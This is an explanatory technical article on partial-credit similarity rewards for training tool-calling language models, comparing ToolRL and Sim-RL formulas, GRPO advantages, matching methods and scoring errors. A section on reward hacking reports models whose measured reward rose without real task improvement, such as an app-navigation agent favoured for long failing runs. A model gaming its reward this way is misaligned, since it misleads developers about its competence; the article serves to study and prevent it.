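# Partial-credit similarity rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

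## What is a partial-credit similarity reward, and why use one?

A partial-credit similarity reward is a score that a program gives a language model's output during training. The closer the output is to a stored correct answer, called the reference, the higher the score. Developers use such rewards to train models that write text and models that call tools, which means writing structured requests to run a named function with named arguments. The usual alternative is a binary reward, which gives full credit if the output passes every check and none otherwise.

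Both kinds belong to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, the score used to come mostly from a second model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A model in training can learn to produce outputs that this scorer overrates, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes RLVR as an attempt to prevent this by replacing the scorer with a verification function.

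*Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR. Its roughly 30,000 prompts were a mix of mathematics problems with known answers and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The original reward was binary, giving 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this small training stage as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

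Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sorts the checks into matching a known answer, executing code, and testing constraints such as output format, all scored 0 or 1. A similarity reward loosens answer matching by scoring how much of the known answer the output reproduces.

### One prompt, three rollouts

In an invented example, the prompt is "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 8 pm", and the model has a function `book_table` with four arguments. The reference is `book_table(restaurant="Luigi's", people=4, day="Friday", time="20:00")`. During training, the model answers the prompt several times, and each answer is called a rollout. The graded reward is the fraction of the four arguments that exactly match the reference, or zero if the function name is wrong.

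| Rollout | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| `book_table`, all four arguments as in the reference | 1 | 1 |
| `book_table`, but with `time="19:00"` | 0 | 0.75 |
| `get_weather(city="Rome")` | 0 | 0 |

The binary reward gives the near miss the same score as the weather lookup, while the graded reward gives it a score much closer to that of the correct call. *STAR* (Ni, Pu et al., 2026), an Alibaba recipe for training very small tool-calling models, uses a more elaborate reward of this kind that also gives partial credit within a single text argument.

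### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The training algorithm determines how a score changes the model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. The older standard method, PPO, trains an extra network, about the same size as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same prompt.

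1. The model writes a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt. Shao and colleagues used 64; Ni and colleagues use 8.
2. The reward program scores them, which gives $r_1, \ldots, r_G$.
3. Training converts each reward into an advantage, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

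4. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The update makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those of rollouts with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of the change, and most versions add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy of the model.

For the three restaurant rollouts, the binary rewards 1, 0 and 0 have mean 0.33 and standard deviation 0.47, so the advantages are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. With the graded rewards, the advantages are 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. Training therefore discourages the near miss as strongly as the weather lookup under the binary reward, but encourages it under the graded reward.

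*SEAL* (2026) states as a lemma that a binary reward gives all failed rollouts in a group the same coefficient in the update, so the update doesn't distinguish an invalid argument from a wrong final answer.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

If every rollout in the group fails instead, the binary rewards are all 0 and so is their mean, which makes every advantage 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards then contribute no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the model, though the penalty for drift may still change it slightly. The advantages are also 0 when every rollout succeeds, but those groups matter less because the model can already solve their prompts.

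If a single rollout succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives the example of a hard prompt with $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, where 43% of groups produce no learning signal. At $p = 0.01$, the same formula gives 92%. The prompts the model could learn the most from are therefore the most likely to be wasted. In the paper's system, which trains a model to rewrite questions for retrieval, every rollout received zero reward in 18.34% of groups.

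The problem can be far worse in tool use. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a voice agent that must call tools against a database while talking to a customer. Their task reward is a product of pass-or-fail checks, so one misheard digit in an order number can make the whole reward zero. With four rollouts per task, only 16% of groups produced any gradient. They then added 0.1 for each tool call that executed successfully and subtracted 0.1 for each that failed. Four failed conversations that had all scored 0 might now score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The share of groups with a gradient rose to 99.6%.

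This is the main case for partial credit, and the arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it has limits. Fan and colleagues' bonus rewards successful execution and uses no reference, so their result supports graded rewards in general more than similarity rewards. A graded reward also helps only if the failures differ in score; eight identical wrong calls still produce no gradient. And the 99.6% counts every group that has a gradient, whether or not it improves the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into that last problem in *Beyond Binary*, where they rewarded each generated program with the fraction of tests it passed. The share of groups without signal fell substantially, yet the trained model could end up worse than one trained on the binary reward. Most tests in a typical suite are easy, and the update mainly favoured rollouts that passed more of the easy ones.

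Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, offer an alternative to partial credit. They keep the binary reward, discard every group that is all right or all wrong, and sample further prompts until the batch is full. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 42% to 50% when they added this filter to their other changes. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter saves computation but doesn't solve the problem, because it discards the hard prompts and concentrates training on those of middling difficulty. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, instead give groups without a success a small bonus for rollouts that differ from one another. This restores a gradient, but it rewards variety without regard to which failure came closest. Ni and colleagues combine partial credit with filtering, using a similarity reward but still discarding groups whose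 rollouts are all entirely wrong or all perfect.

### Measures of overlap

"Closest" needs a definition. For sets, such as a set of tool calls, four related measures are in common use. Let $O$ be the set of items in the output and $R$ the set in the reference, with $|\cdot|$ for the number of items:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|O \cap R|}{|O \cup R|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|O \cap R|}{|O|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|O \cap R|}{|R|}$$

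$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference contains three calls, `get_weather`, `book_table` and `send_invite`, and the model produces four, `get_weather`, `book_table`, `play_music` and `set_alarm`. The two sets share two calls and contain five distinct calls in total.

- IoU, or intersection over union, is 2/5 = 0.40. It falls with every missing call and with every surplus one.
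- Precision is 2/4 = 0.50, the share of the output that belongs there. A model could keep it high by making only one safe call.
- Recall is 2/3 = 0.67, the share of the reference that the model found. A model could keep it high by calling everything.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.57. It is low if either of the two is low.

For a single pair of sets, F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank outputs in the same order, but F1 is higher for any partial match. Any of these measures can also produce a binary reward if a threshold is applied. For example, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* describes an image task that gives a reward of 1 if the IoU between the model's region and the true one is at least 0.9.

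Text needs a measure that respects word order. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, supplied the one that most concerns us here, ROUGE-L, as part of a package for evaluating summaries; the *ROUGE* measures count units such as word sequences that a machine's summary has in common with ideal summaries by people. ROUGE-L rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the output has $n$ words and the reference $m$, then

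$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m} \qquad \text{ROUGE-L } F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}}{n+m}$$

If the reference is "the flight leaves at nine", the wrong output "the flight leaves at ten" shares the four words "the flight leaves at" with it and scores 8/10 = 0.80. The correct output "departure is at nine" shares only "at nine" and scores 4/9 = 0.44, so the wrong answer scores nearly twice as high as the right one.

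### Scoring errors and reward hacking

The flight example shows both errors a similarity reward can make on a single output. Over-rewarding means giving a wrong output substantial reward because it resembles the reference, as with the 0.80 for "ten". Excessive penalisation means giving a valid output little or no reward because it differs from the reference, as with the 0.44 for the paraphrase.

Binary rewards also make the second error, often more severely. In one of Ni and colleagues' examples, the user asks whether a website runs WordPress, and the model calls the right function with the right address but omits a browser setting that has a default value. Exact matching gives this functionally correct call 0. Their similarity reward gives it 0.5, which is better but still half of the 1 it should get.

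Reward hacking differs from a scoring error in that it is a result of training, in which the model's measured reward rises without the model getting better at the intended task. A scoring error can occur without reward hacking. For example, the call that booked Luigi's at the wrong hour earned 0.75, but the correct call still had the highest advantage in that group, and continued training could well have settled on it. Hacking begins when the updates move the model toward outputs that receive undeserved credit.

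Step-by-step credit that looks harmless can create that pressure, as it did for an agent trained to operate phone apps. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) reports a training run in which a judge model gave 1 point for each successful step, over at most 30 steps, and finishing the task added 10. A long rollout that failed could therefore score higher than a short one that succeeded. Within a group, a rollout's advantage depended largely on its total step credit and much less on whether it completed the task. The researchers replaced this reward with one that subtracted points for wrong actions and failed endings.

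Reward hacking can still happen when a program does the scoring. Mroueh says verifiable rewards resist it better than learned preference models do, but points to Lambert and colleagues' own experiments, where weakening the penalty for drift led to over-optimisation on the prompts with checkable constraints.

### The claim for similarity scoring

Ni and colleagues argue for similarity rewards in training models to call tools. A tool-calling prompt often has several valid solutions, and realistic tool responses are hard to simulate during training. They write that reward design therefore often relies on process reward models, which judge individual steps, or on parsing each call into an abstract syntax tree and checking its parts. Their alternative first checks the format, then scores tool calls with a formula modelled on IoU and plain-text answers with ROUGE-L. They say this takes little computation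 and allows fine distinctions between outputs while "effectively mitigating issues of over-rewarding or excessive penalization".

The fine distinctions follow almost directly from having a continuous score. It is also plausible that the reward saves compute over a process reward model, because comparing strings takes very little compute next to running a second model. The advantage over syntax trees is less obvious, because Ni and colleagues' own reward has to parse every call before it can compare the arguments, and parsing takes little compute anyway.

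The claim about scoring errors is the difficult one. If the booking function in the Luigi's example accepts "8 pm" as readily as "20:00", a rollout with `time="8 pm"` is valid, but the graded rule gives it 0.75, the same score as a rollout that books the wrong hour. Making the rule more lenient or stricter raises or lowers both scores together. To limit both errors, a similarity measure has to rate outputs with harmless differences as closer to the reference than outputs with harmful ones, and the definitions of IoU and ROUGE-L don't guarantee this.

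## How does an IoU-style reward score a set of tool calls?

IoU counts each item as either shared or not shared. This works badly for tool calls, because two calls can name the same function and differ in one argument out of four. If only identical calls counted as shared, one wrong digit would exclude a call from the intersection, and the reward for a prompt with a single reference call would be binary again. An IoU-style reward therefore needs a way to pair output calls with reference calls and give partial credit to pairs that partly match.

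Two published designs, ToolRL and Sim-RL, score a set of tool calls differently. In the example used for both, a user asks for the weather in San Francisco in Celsius and the time on the US west coast.

- Reference: `get_weather(city="San Francisco", unit="C")` and `get_time(zone="PST")`
- Output: `get_weather(city="San Jose", unit="C")` and `get_news(topic="x")`

The output has the wrong city and the wrong second tool, so a binary reward gives it 0. This example assumes that the output's format is correct and that `get_news` is a function available to the model that takes a `topic` argument.

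### ToolRL

*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2025) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 4,000 tool-use examples. It split multi-step conversations into single steps and put the earlier dialogue in the prompt, so the reward compares each step's calls only with the reference calls for that step.

Let $P$ be the calls in the output, $G$ the calls in the reference, $N_P$ and $N_G$ the sets of function names in each, and $p_g$ the output call paired with reference call $g$. The correctness reward adds up an IoU over function names, an IoU over argument names for each reference call, and one point for every argument value that matches exactly:

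$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|} \qquad r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{g \in G} \frac{|\text{keys}(g) \cap \text{keys}(p_g)|}{|\text{keys}(g) \cup \text{keys}(p_g)|}$$

$$r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{g \in G}\; \sum_{k \in \text{keys}(g)} \mathbb{1}\big[g[k] = p_g[k]\big]$$

Here $\text{keys}(g)$ is the set of argument names in $g$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 otherwise. Qian and colleagues leave the pairing implicit in their notation, so these formulas follow *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026), which uses the same reward and writes the pairing out.

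The program chooses the pairing with the highest total, $R_{\max}$. It then divides by the highest total any output could reach, $S_{\max}$, and stretches the result to a range from −3 to 3:

$$S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_{g \in G} |\text{keys}(g)| \qquad R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

A separate format reward adds 1 if the required tags for thoughts, tool calls and replies all appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The total reward therefore ranges from −3 to 4.

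For the example output:

- The two sets of function names share `get_weather` and contain three names in total, which gives 1/3.
- The weather calls have the same argument names, which gives 1. `get_time` and `get_news` have none in common, which gives 0.
- Of the three values in the reference, only `unit="C"` matches, which gives 1.
- The total is 2.33 out of a possible 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so $R_{\text{correct}}$ = 6 × 2.33/6 − 3 = −0.67. The format reward brings the whole reward to 0.33.

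The minus sign in −0.67 has no meaning of its own under GRPO. Subtracting the group mean removes any constant added to every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any common factor. If every rollout in a group has the same format score, a scale from −3 to 3 therefore trains the model exactly as a scale from 0 to 1 would, and −0.67 is equivalent to 0.39. The range matters only relative to the format reward, which spans one point while correctness spans six. Qian and colleagues give correctness more weight to help prevent reward hacking, since a model might otherwise exploit the format reward without learning the task.

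The weights inside the correctness reward depend on the prompt. Function names are worth one point in total, however many calls the reference contains. In the example, that is a sixth of the maximum. With five reference calls of three arguments each, $S_{\max}$ is 21, of which values account for 15 and function names for 1. This weighting has some merit, because most of the weight falls on the part that models find hardest. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which built on ToolRL's reward, found that models usually learn function names and argument names together, and that values are much harder.

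Qian and colleagues say in their conference slides that the breakdown "allows partial credit and pinpoints specific errors". A person can pinpoint errors by reading the separate parts, but GRPO uses only their sum and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout has one wrong city, its reward doesn't identify the city as the problem. The model can learn that only by comparison with rollouts that got the city right.

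### Sim-RL

The similarity reward in STAR, which Ni and colleagues call Sim-RL, starts with a format check that is much stricter than ToolRL's, which checks only the tags. The output must contain exactly one block of reasoning, and each call must be a JSON object with a name and arguments inside the right tags. The function must be one of those available, and every argument name must appear in that function's definition. An output that breaks any of these rules, for example by calling an invented function, scores −1 whatever else it contains.

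If the format is correct, the program compares paired calls argument by argument:

$$\text{sim}(p, g) = \frac{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{keys}(p) \cap \text{keys}(g)} s(p_k, g_k)}{|\text{keys}(p) \cup \text{keys}(g)|}$$

For strings, $s$ is the ROUGE-L F1 score. For all other values, it is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A missing or extra argument adds to the denominator but not the numerator. If neither call has any arguments, the similarity is 1.

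The reward for the whole set then has the shape of an IoU, with the summed similarities in place of a count of shared items:

$$R_{\text{fc}} = \frac{\sum \text{sim}(p, g)}{|P| + |G| - |P \cap G|}$$

The sum runs over pairs of calls with the same function name. In the example, "San Jose" and "San Francisco" have two words each and share one, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.5. The unit matches, so the weather pair has a similarity of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. `get_news` is unpaired. If $|P \cap G|$ means the number of paired calls, the union is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and the reward is 0.75/3 = 0.25.

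The half credit for the city comes only from the shared word "San". "Oakland" would have scored 0, though it is geographically much closer to San Francisco than San Jose is.

### The same outputs under both rewards

Since GRPO compares rollouts with one another, how a reward ranks them matters more than the absolute value of any single score. The table applies the printed formulas to several outputs for the same reference. It omits ToolRL's format point, which every output would earn, and uses the number of paired calls for $|P \cap G|$.

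| Output | ToolRL correctness (−3 to 3) | Sim-RL (0 to 1) | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reference calls | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Both, plus a second `get_weather` for another city | 3.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Both, plus `get_news(topic="x")` | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Correct `get_weather`, plus `get_news(zone="PST")` | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Correct `get_weather` only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| San Jose, plus `get_news(topic="x")` | −0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |

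ToolRL's formula penalizes surplus calls only slightly. A call to a new function lowers only the IoU over function names, and an extra call to a function already in the reference doesn't lower the score, because a set contains each name once. Sim-RL counts individual calls, so each surplus call enlarges the denominator.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how a team at the e-commerce company Shopee trained CompassMax-V3-Thinking with a reward modelled on ToolRL's. The model is "hundred-billion-scale", far larger than the ones Qian and colleagues trained. The report states that the matching penalises both missing and spurious calls. Its formulas do penalise missing calls, but they penalise spurious ones only through function names. The report is evidence that developers use such a reward on very large models, but much weaker evidence that the reward helps, because Shopee combined it with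 many other changes to training.

The two rewards also disagree about the rows with a single correct call. ToolRL's formula scores the output with `get_news(zone="PST")` far above the one that stops after the correct weather call. Sim-RL ranks them the other way round. The cause is that ToolRL's printed formula gives credit for argument names and values even when the function is wrong, so "PST" earns its points as an argument to a news search. (The row assumes that `get_news` accepts a `zone`; otherwise Sim-RL gives −1.)

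Later versions of the formula remove this credit by gating, which means rewarding one part of an output only if a prerequisite part is correct. Feng and colleagues say they keep ToolRL's original reward definitions, but their restatement counts argument names only if the function name is right. *HiDiffTIR* (2026) multiplies each pair's score by 1 if the function names match and by 0 if they don't. *MATCH* (2026) also gates arguments on the function name, and calls the problem with ungated rewards "credit leakage". It still doesn't penalize surplus calls, since unmatched calls neither gain nor lose credit.

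ToolRL and Sim-RL can also rank outputs in opposite orders when one has a format error. Suppose a rollout makes both reference calls perfectly but omits its block of reasoning. ToolRL's formulas add the two rewards, so the rollout scores 3 in total, above the San Jose output's 0.33. Under Sim-RL it scores −1, below the San Jose output's 0.25. Sim-RL's order makes sense if the developer needs the reasoning block to parse the output at all, while ToolRL's makes sense if the block is only a training convention.

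A third formula, from *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), gives 0.2 for a readable format, up to 0.3 for the fraction of reference calls whose function appears in the output, and up to 0.5 for correct arguments, then subtracts 0.1 for each call beyond the number in the reference. The San Jose output scores 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.60. The argument term averages only over paired calls, so the missing `get_time` doesn't lower it, and an output with only the correct weather call would score 0.85. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the three formulas score the San Jose output 0.25, 0.39 and 0.60.

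### STAR's equation and pseudocode

The Sim-RL score of 0.25 is based on the equation in the STAR paper, but the paper's pseudocode differs from it. The pseudocode stores $|P| + |G|$ in a variable named "union size" and does not subtract the intersection. Under the pseudocode, an output with $n$ calls that all match the reference would score $n/2n$ = 0.5, and the San Jose output would score 0.75/4 = 0.19.

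The paper's worked cases fit the equation rather than the pseudocode. In one, the model writes "a4" where the reference has "A4". ROUGE-L ignores case, and Ni and colleagues list the reward as 1.0, where the pseudocode would give 0.5. For the WordPress call with the missing browser setting, they list 0.5, where the pseudocode would give 0.25. The equation produces the listed scores only if $|P \cap G|$ counts paired calls. Neither output call is identical to its reference call, so a literal intersection would be empty and the equation would give the same low scores as the pseudocode.

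Ni and colleagues' filter for uninformative groups is another sign, because it identifies a group of perfect rollouts by a mean reward of exactly 1. Under the pseudocode, a group of perfect tool calls would have a mean reward of 0.5, so the filter would not remove it.

All this makes the equation the better guide to what Ni and colleagues intended, but it doesn't establish which formula they used in training. On prompts with one reference call and one output call, the pseudocode only halves the reward, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that unless some rollouts in the group have format errors. With several calls, the choice of formula can change how rollouts rank. Suppose the reference has two calls and a rollout makes one of them perfectly. It scores 1/2 under the equation and 1/3 under the pseudocode. If it also attempts the other call, with the right function and a similarity of $s$, the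 scores become $(1+s)/2$ and $(1+s)/4$. The attempt never lowers the score under the equation, but it does under the pseudocode whenever $s$ is below 1/3, so training on the pseudocode would give a model some incentive to leave out calls it is unsure of.

Feng and colleagues make a slip similar to the one in STAR. Their printed value term divides by the number of values, which normally limits each call to one point, but the range they state is the one for ToolRL's undivided sum. When reproducing such a reward, running it on a perfect answer before training can help catch these slips.

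### Greedy and optimal matching

In the San Francisco example the pairing was obvious, because no function appeared twice. Suppose instead that a user wants the weather in Paris in Celsius and in Rome in Fahrenheit. The reference then has two calls to the same function:

- `get_weather(city="Paris", unit="C")`
- `get_weather(city="Rome", unit="F")`

The model calls `get_weather(city="Paris", unit="F")` and then `get_weather(city="Paris", unit="C")`. Sim-RL's program uses greedy matching. It goes through the output calls in the order the model wrote them, pairs each with the most similar unmatched reference call that has the same function name, and never revises a pairing.

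1. The call for Paris in Fahrenheit has one argument in common with each reference call, so its similarity to both is 0.5. The program breaks the tie by taking the reference call that comes first, which is Paris in Celsius.
2. The call for Paris in Celsius would have been a perfect match for that reference call, but only Rome in Fahrenheit is left. The similarity is 0.
3. The total is 0.5 and the union is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so the reward is 0.25.

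If the model writes the same two calls in the opposite order, Paris in Celsius matches perfectly, Paris in Fahrenheit is paired with Rome, and the reward is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The two outputs request the same information, but this one gets three times the reward. If both occurred in one GRPO group, training would push the model toward this order, even though the order doesn't matter to the task.

Optimal matching, which ToolRL uses, avoids this by choosing the set of pairs with the highest total. Here it would give 0.75 for either order. The extra computation is negligible at this size, since two calls allow only two complete pairings and five allow only 120. A standard assignment algorithm can find the best pairing without trying them all.

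Greedy matching does less harm in Sim-RL than this example may suggest. It can't lower the score of a fully correct output, because each call has a perfect match and taking it never leaves another call without one. Its errors are limited to outputs that are partly correct and contain repeated functions.

A looser rule for pairing calls removes that protection. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* describes greedy pairing by function name. If the program ignores arguments when pairing calls, a model that makes both weather calls correctly but puts Rome first gets no credit for arguments, so its reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

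*AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, uses maximum matching for this reason. One of its settings accepts a call that contains every argument in the reference, even if it also contains others. Suppose the reference has `search(query="jazz")` and `search(query="jazz", limit=5)`, and the model makes the same two calls in reverse order. The call with the limit satisfies both reference calls, but the call without it satisfies only the plain search. A program that accepts the first fit can pair the call with the limit to the plain search, which leaves the other call unmatched and causes the program to reject a correct run. Maximum matching finds the largest possible number of valid pairs, so it accepts the run.

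### Order and timing

Even with optimal matching, a set of calls doesn't record when the model made them. This matters when one call needs the result of another, as when a booking needs an identifier that only a search can supply, but not for independent calls such as two weather lookups. Qian and colleagues largely avoid the problem by scoring one step at a time, so a booking call made during the search step counts as surplus. Under their formula, though, the model loses only part of the single point for function names by making that call.

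For runs with several turns, *AuditKIT* adds separate scores for turn structure. Its documentation gives three runs that have the same F1 over calls and differ only in how the model grouped those calls into turns. Low turn-structure recall means that the model made independent calls one after another when the reference puts them in the same turn. Low precision means that it made dependent calls together, before their inputs existed. The second fault is more serious, because a booking sent before the search has returned an identifier will normally fail, while making independent calls one at a time takes longer but can still complete the task.

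## When does the score pay a wrong call or punish a right one?

After pairing an output call with a reference call, a program compares their names and arguments as text, but the user cares about what the call does. Changing one character can make a call do something very different, and the same action can be written with almost entirely different words. The examples below are invented unless a source is named. They give ToolRL's correctness score as a fraction of its maximum, so every reward runs from 0 to 1.

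### Text overlap on arguments

Sim-RL scores each string argument with ROUGE-L, so the result depends on the tokeniser, the rule that splits text into words. Ni and colleagues don't name the one they used. The usual Python implementation lowercases the text and splits it at every character that isn't an unaccented letter or a digit. It turns "2026-12-05" into three words, two of which also appear in "2026-12-06", so the wrong date scores 4/6 = 0.67. (A tokeniser that splits only at spaces would treat each date as one word and give the wrong one 0.)

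The same tokeniser produces these scores:

| Reference | Output | ROUGE-L F1 | Is the output right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2026-12-05` | `2026-12-06` | 0.67 | No |
| `anna.lee@example.com` | `anna.li@example.com` | 0.75 | No |
| `price > 100` | `price < 100` | 1.00 | No |
| `New York City` | `Kansas City` | 0.40 | No |
| `New York City` | `NYC` | 0 | Yes, if the function knows the abbreviation |
| `20:00` | `8 pm` | 0 | Yes, if the function accepts this format |
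| `São Paulo` | `Sao Paulo` | 0.40 | Usually |

The filter on price is the worst case, because the tokeniser deletes the only character that differs and the wrong argument gets full credit. The tokeniser can also delete all of a correct argument, such as "+" or one written entirely in Chinese characters, so even an exact copy of the reference scores 0.

Changing one word out of fifty usually does little damage to a summary, but in a call's argument the changed word may be the only one that matters. An output that replaces one word in a string of $n$ words scores $(n-1)/n$ whichever word it is, so a three-word date with one wrong word scores 0.67 whether it is off by a day or a year.

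Suppose the reference is `get_weather(city="New York City", unit="C")`. Under Sim-RL, a call with "NYC" scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50 and a call with "Kansas City" scores (0.40 + 1)/2 = 0.70. A rollout that matches the reference exactly still gets the highest score. The order of the other two matters most in groups with no exact match, which are the groups partial credit is meant to help.

ToolRL requires argument values to match exactly, which removes the partial credit for a similar date but not the credit for the rest of the call. If a flight booking has three arguments and the only error is a date that is off by one day, it scores 0.89 under Sim-RL and 0.80 under ToolRL. Exact matching also treats "NYC" as wrong.

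The size of the scoring error can depend on which data type the function's developer chose for an argument. Sim-RL gives partial credit only for strings, so a list has to match exactly. If a function takes its recipients as the string "ann, bob, cara", an output that leaves out Cara scores 0.80 for that argument. If the function takes a list of the same three names, the same omission scores 0, and so does the full list in a different order.

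A developer can avoid many of these errors by choosing a comparison for each kind of argument. They can parse dates and times before comparing them, ignore order in lists where it has no effect, and require exact equality for email addresses and account numbers. This takes more work than applying one text measure to everything, and someone has to decide which differences are harmless. If the tools can run during training, the developer can instead execute the calls and accept any alternative that works.

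### Optional arguments

In Ni and colleagues' WordPress example, the call that omits the default browser setting, `user_agent`, scores 0.5 because only the web address matches, out of two argument names across both calls. The penalty depends on how many optional arguments the reference includes. If the reference had listed four defaults beside the address, the same working call would have scored 0.2.

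Whether 0.5 is a good score depends on what else is in the group. It is better than the binary reward's 0, but suppose another rollout includes the browser setting and checks the wrong website:

| Output | Does it do the task? | Binary | ToolRL | Sim-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `url="https://example.com"`, no `user_agent` | Yes | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| `url="https://example.org"`, `user_agent` as in the reference | No | 0 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

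Both graded rewards score the call that checks the wrong website higher than the one that works, while the binary reward scores them equally. The gap is larger under Sim-RL because the wrong address gets two thirds of a point for "https" and "example".

In the opposite case, the reference omits a default and the output states it. Sim-RL again gives 0.5, since the union of argument names is the same size. ToolRL gives 0.83, because its maximum depends on the number of arguments in the reference, which is now one instead of two. ToolRL therefore penalizes leaving out a default more than adding one.

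Penalising a correct call because it treats default arguments differently from the reference may do limited harm when the references are consistent. If they always spell out `user_agent`, the model can learn to do so too, and the only downside is a slightly longer call. But if some references include defaults and others leave them out, the model has no rule to learn, and the differences in reward become noise.

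A fairly easy fix is to fill in every missing default in both calls before comparing them. The WordPress call would then score 1. In the sample prompt that Ni and colleagues print, the function definitions list default values, and their format check already uses such definitions to validate argument names. The fix wouldn't work for functions whose definitions leave out the default, and it shouldn't give credit where the reference call uses a value other than the default.

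### Arguments attached to the wrong function

The errors so far involve calls to the right function. ToolRL's formula, as Qian and colleagues print it, also gives credit for arguments when the function is wrong, as in `get_news(zone="PST")`. The problem grows with the number of arguments.

Suppose the user wants to book a table and the reference is `book_table(restaurant="Luigi's", day="Friday", time="20:00")`. A call can earn up to five points, with one for the function name, one for the argument names and three for the values.

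- `cancel_table` with the same three arguments earns nothing for its name, 1 for its argument names and 3 for its values. It scores 4/5.
- `book_table` with the wrong restaurant, day and time earns 1 for its name, 1 for its argument names and nothing for its values. It scores 2/5.

On ToolRL's scale from −3 to 3, the cancellation scores 1.8 and the booking scores −0.6. If a GRPO group contained only these two calls, the cancellation would have an advantage of 1 and the booking an advantage of −1. Neither call does what the user asked, but the higher-scoring one might cancel a reservation the user already has.

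For a call with $k$ arguments, the wrong function with every argument right scores $(k+1)/(k+2)$, and the right function with every value wrong scores $2/(k+2)$. With one argument, both score 2/3. With ten, they score 0.92 and 0.17.

All this follows from the printed formula, but the program that trained the models may behave differently. If the program pairs only calls with the same function name, the cancellation is left unpaired and scores 0. Project Lifelong Agents' page on ToolRL describes value credit as an exact match for each key "in matched tool calls", which leaves unclear whether matched calls must have the same name.

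The leak also needs two functions with the same argument names. Such pairs are common in practice, since booking and cancelling, or buying and selling, tend to take the same inputs. They are probably rarer in a quarter of ToolRL's 4,000 training examples, which come from a dataset that replaces function and argument names with random ones so that the model has to rely on the descriptions.

### Calls with many arguments

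ToolRL's formula gives a point for each argument value, so when a prompt needs several calls, the call with the most arguments counts most toward the score. Suppose a shop's assistant must cancel an order and then email the customer to confirm the cancellation. The reference has `cancel_order` with one argument, the order number, and `send_email` with six. The maximum score is 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 points, seven of them for argument values.

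An output with only the email earns 0.5 points for function names, 1 for argument names and 6 for values, for a normalized score of 0.75. An output with only the cancellation earns 0.5, 1 and 1, for a normalized score of 0.25. Confirming a cancellation that never happened therefore scores three times as much as cancelling the order without sending the email. An output that makes both calls but cancels the wrong order scores 0.90, the same as one whose only mistake is the email's priority setting.

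Sim-RL divides each call's matches by its number of argument names, so each reference call has the same weight and either call alone scores 0.50. This is more even, but still arbitrary when one call matters more than the other. Arguments within a call also count equally. A ten-argument bank transfer with only the account number wrong scores 0.90 under Sim-RL, if the wrong number shares no word with the right one, and 0.92 under ToolRL.

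### Gating

The gated reward in *MATCH*, from September 2026, makes each kind of credit depend on the one before it. For a reference call $g$ and an output call $p$ it gives

$$s(g,p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the function names differ} \\ 0.4 & \text{if only the names match} \\ 0.7 & \text{if the names and the sets of argument names match} \\ 1 & \text{if all values match as well} \end{cases}$$

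The score gives a weight of 0.4 to the function name, 0.3 to the argument names and 0.3 to the values. The program goes through the reference calls in order, pairs each with the highest-scoring unused output call to the same function, and averages the results over the reference calls. It adds a small bonus for a correct format or subtracts the same amount for an incorrect one, and it gives a fixed penalty if a required block of tool calls is missing.

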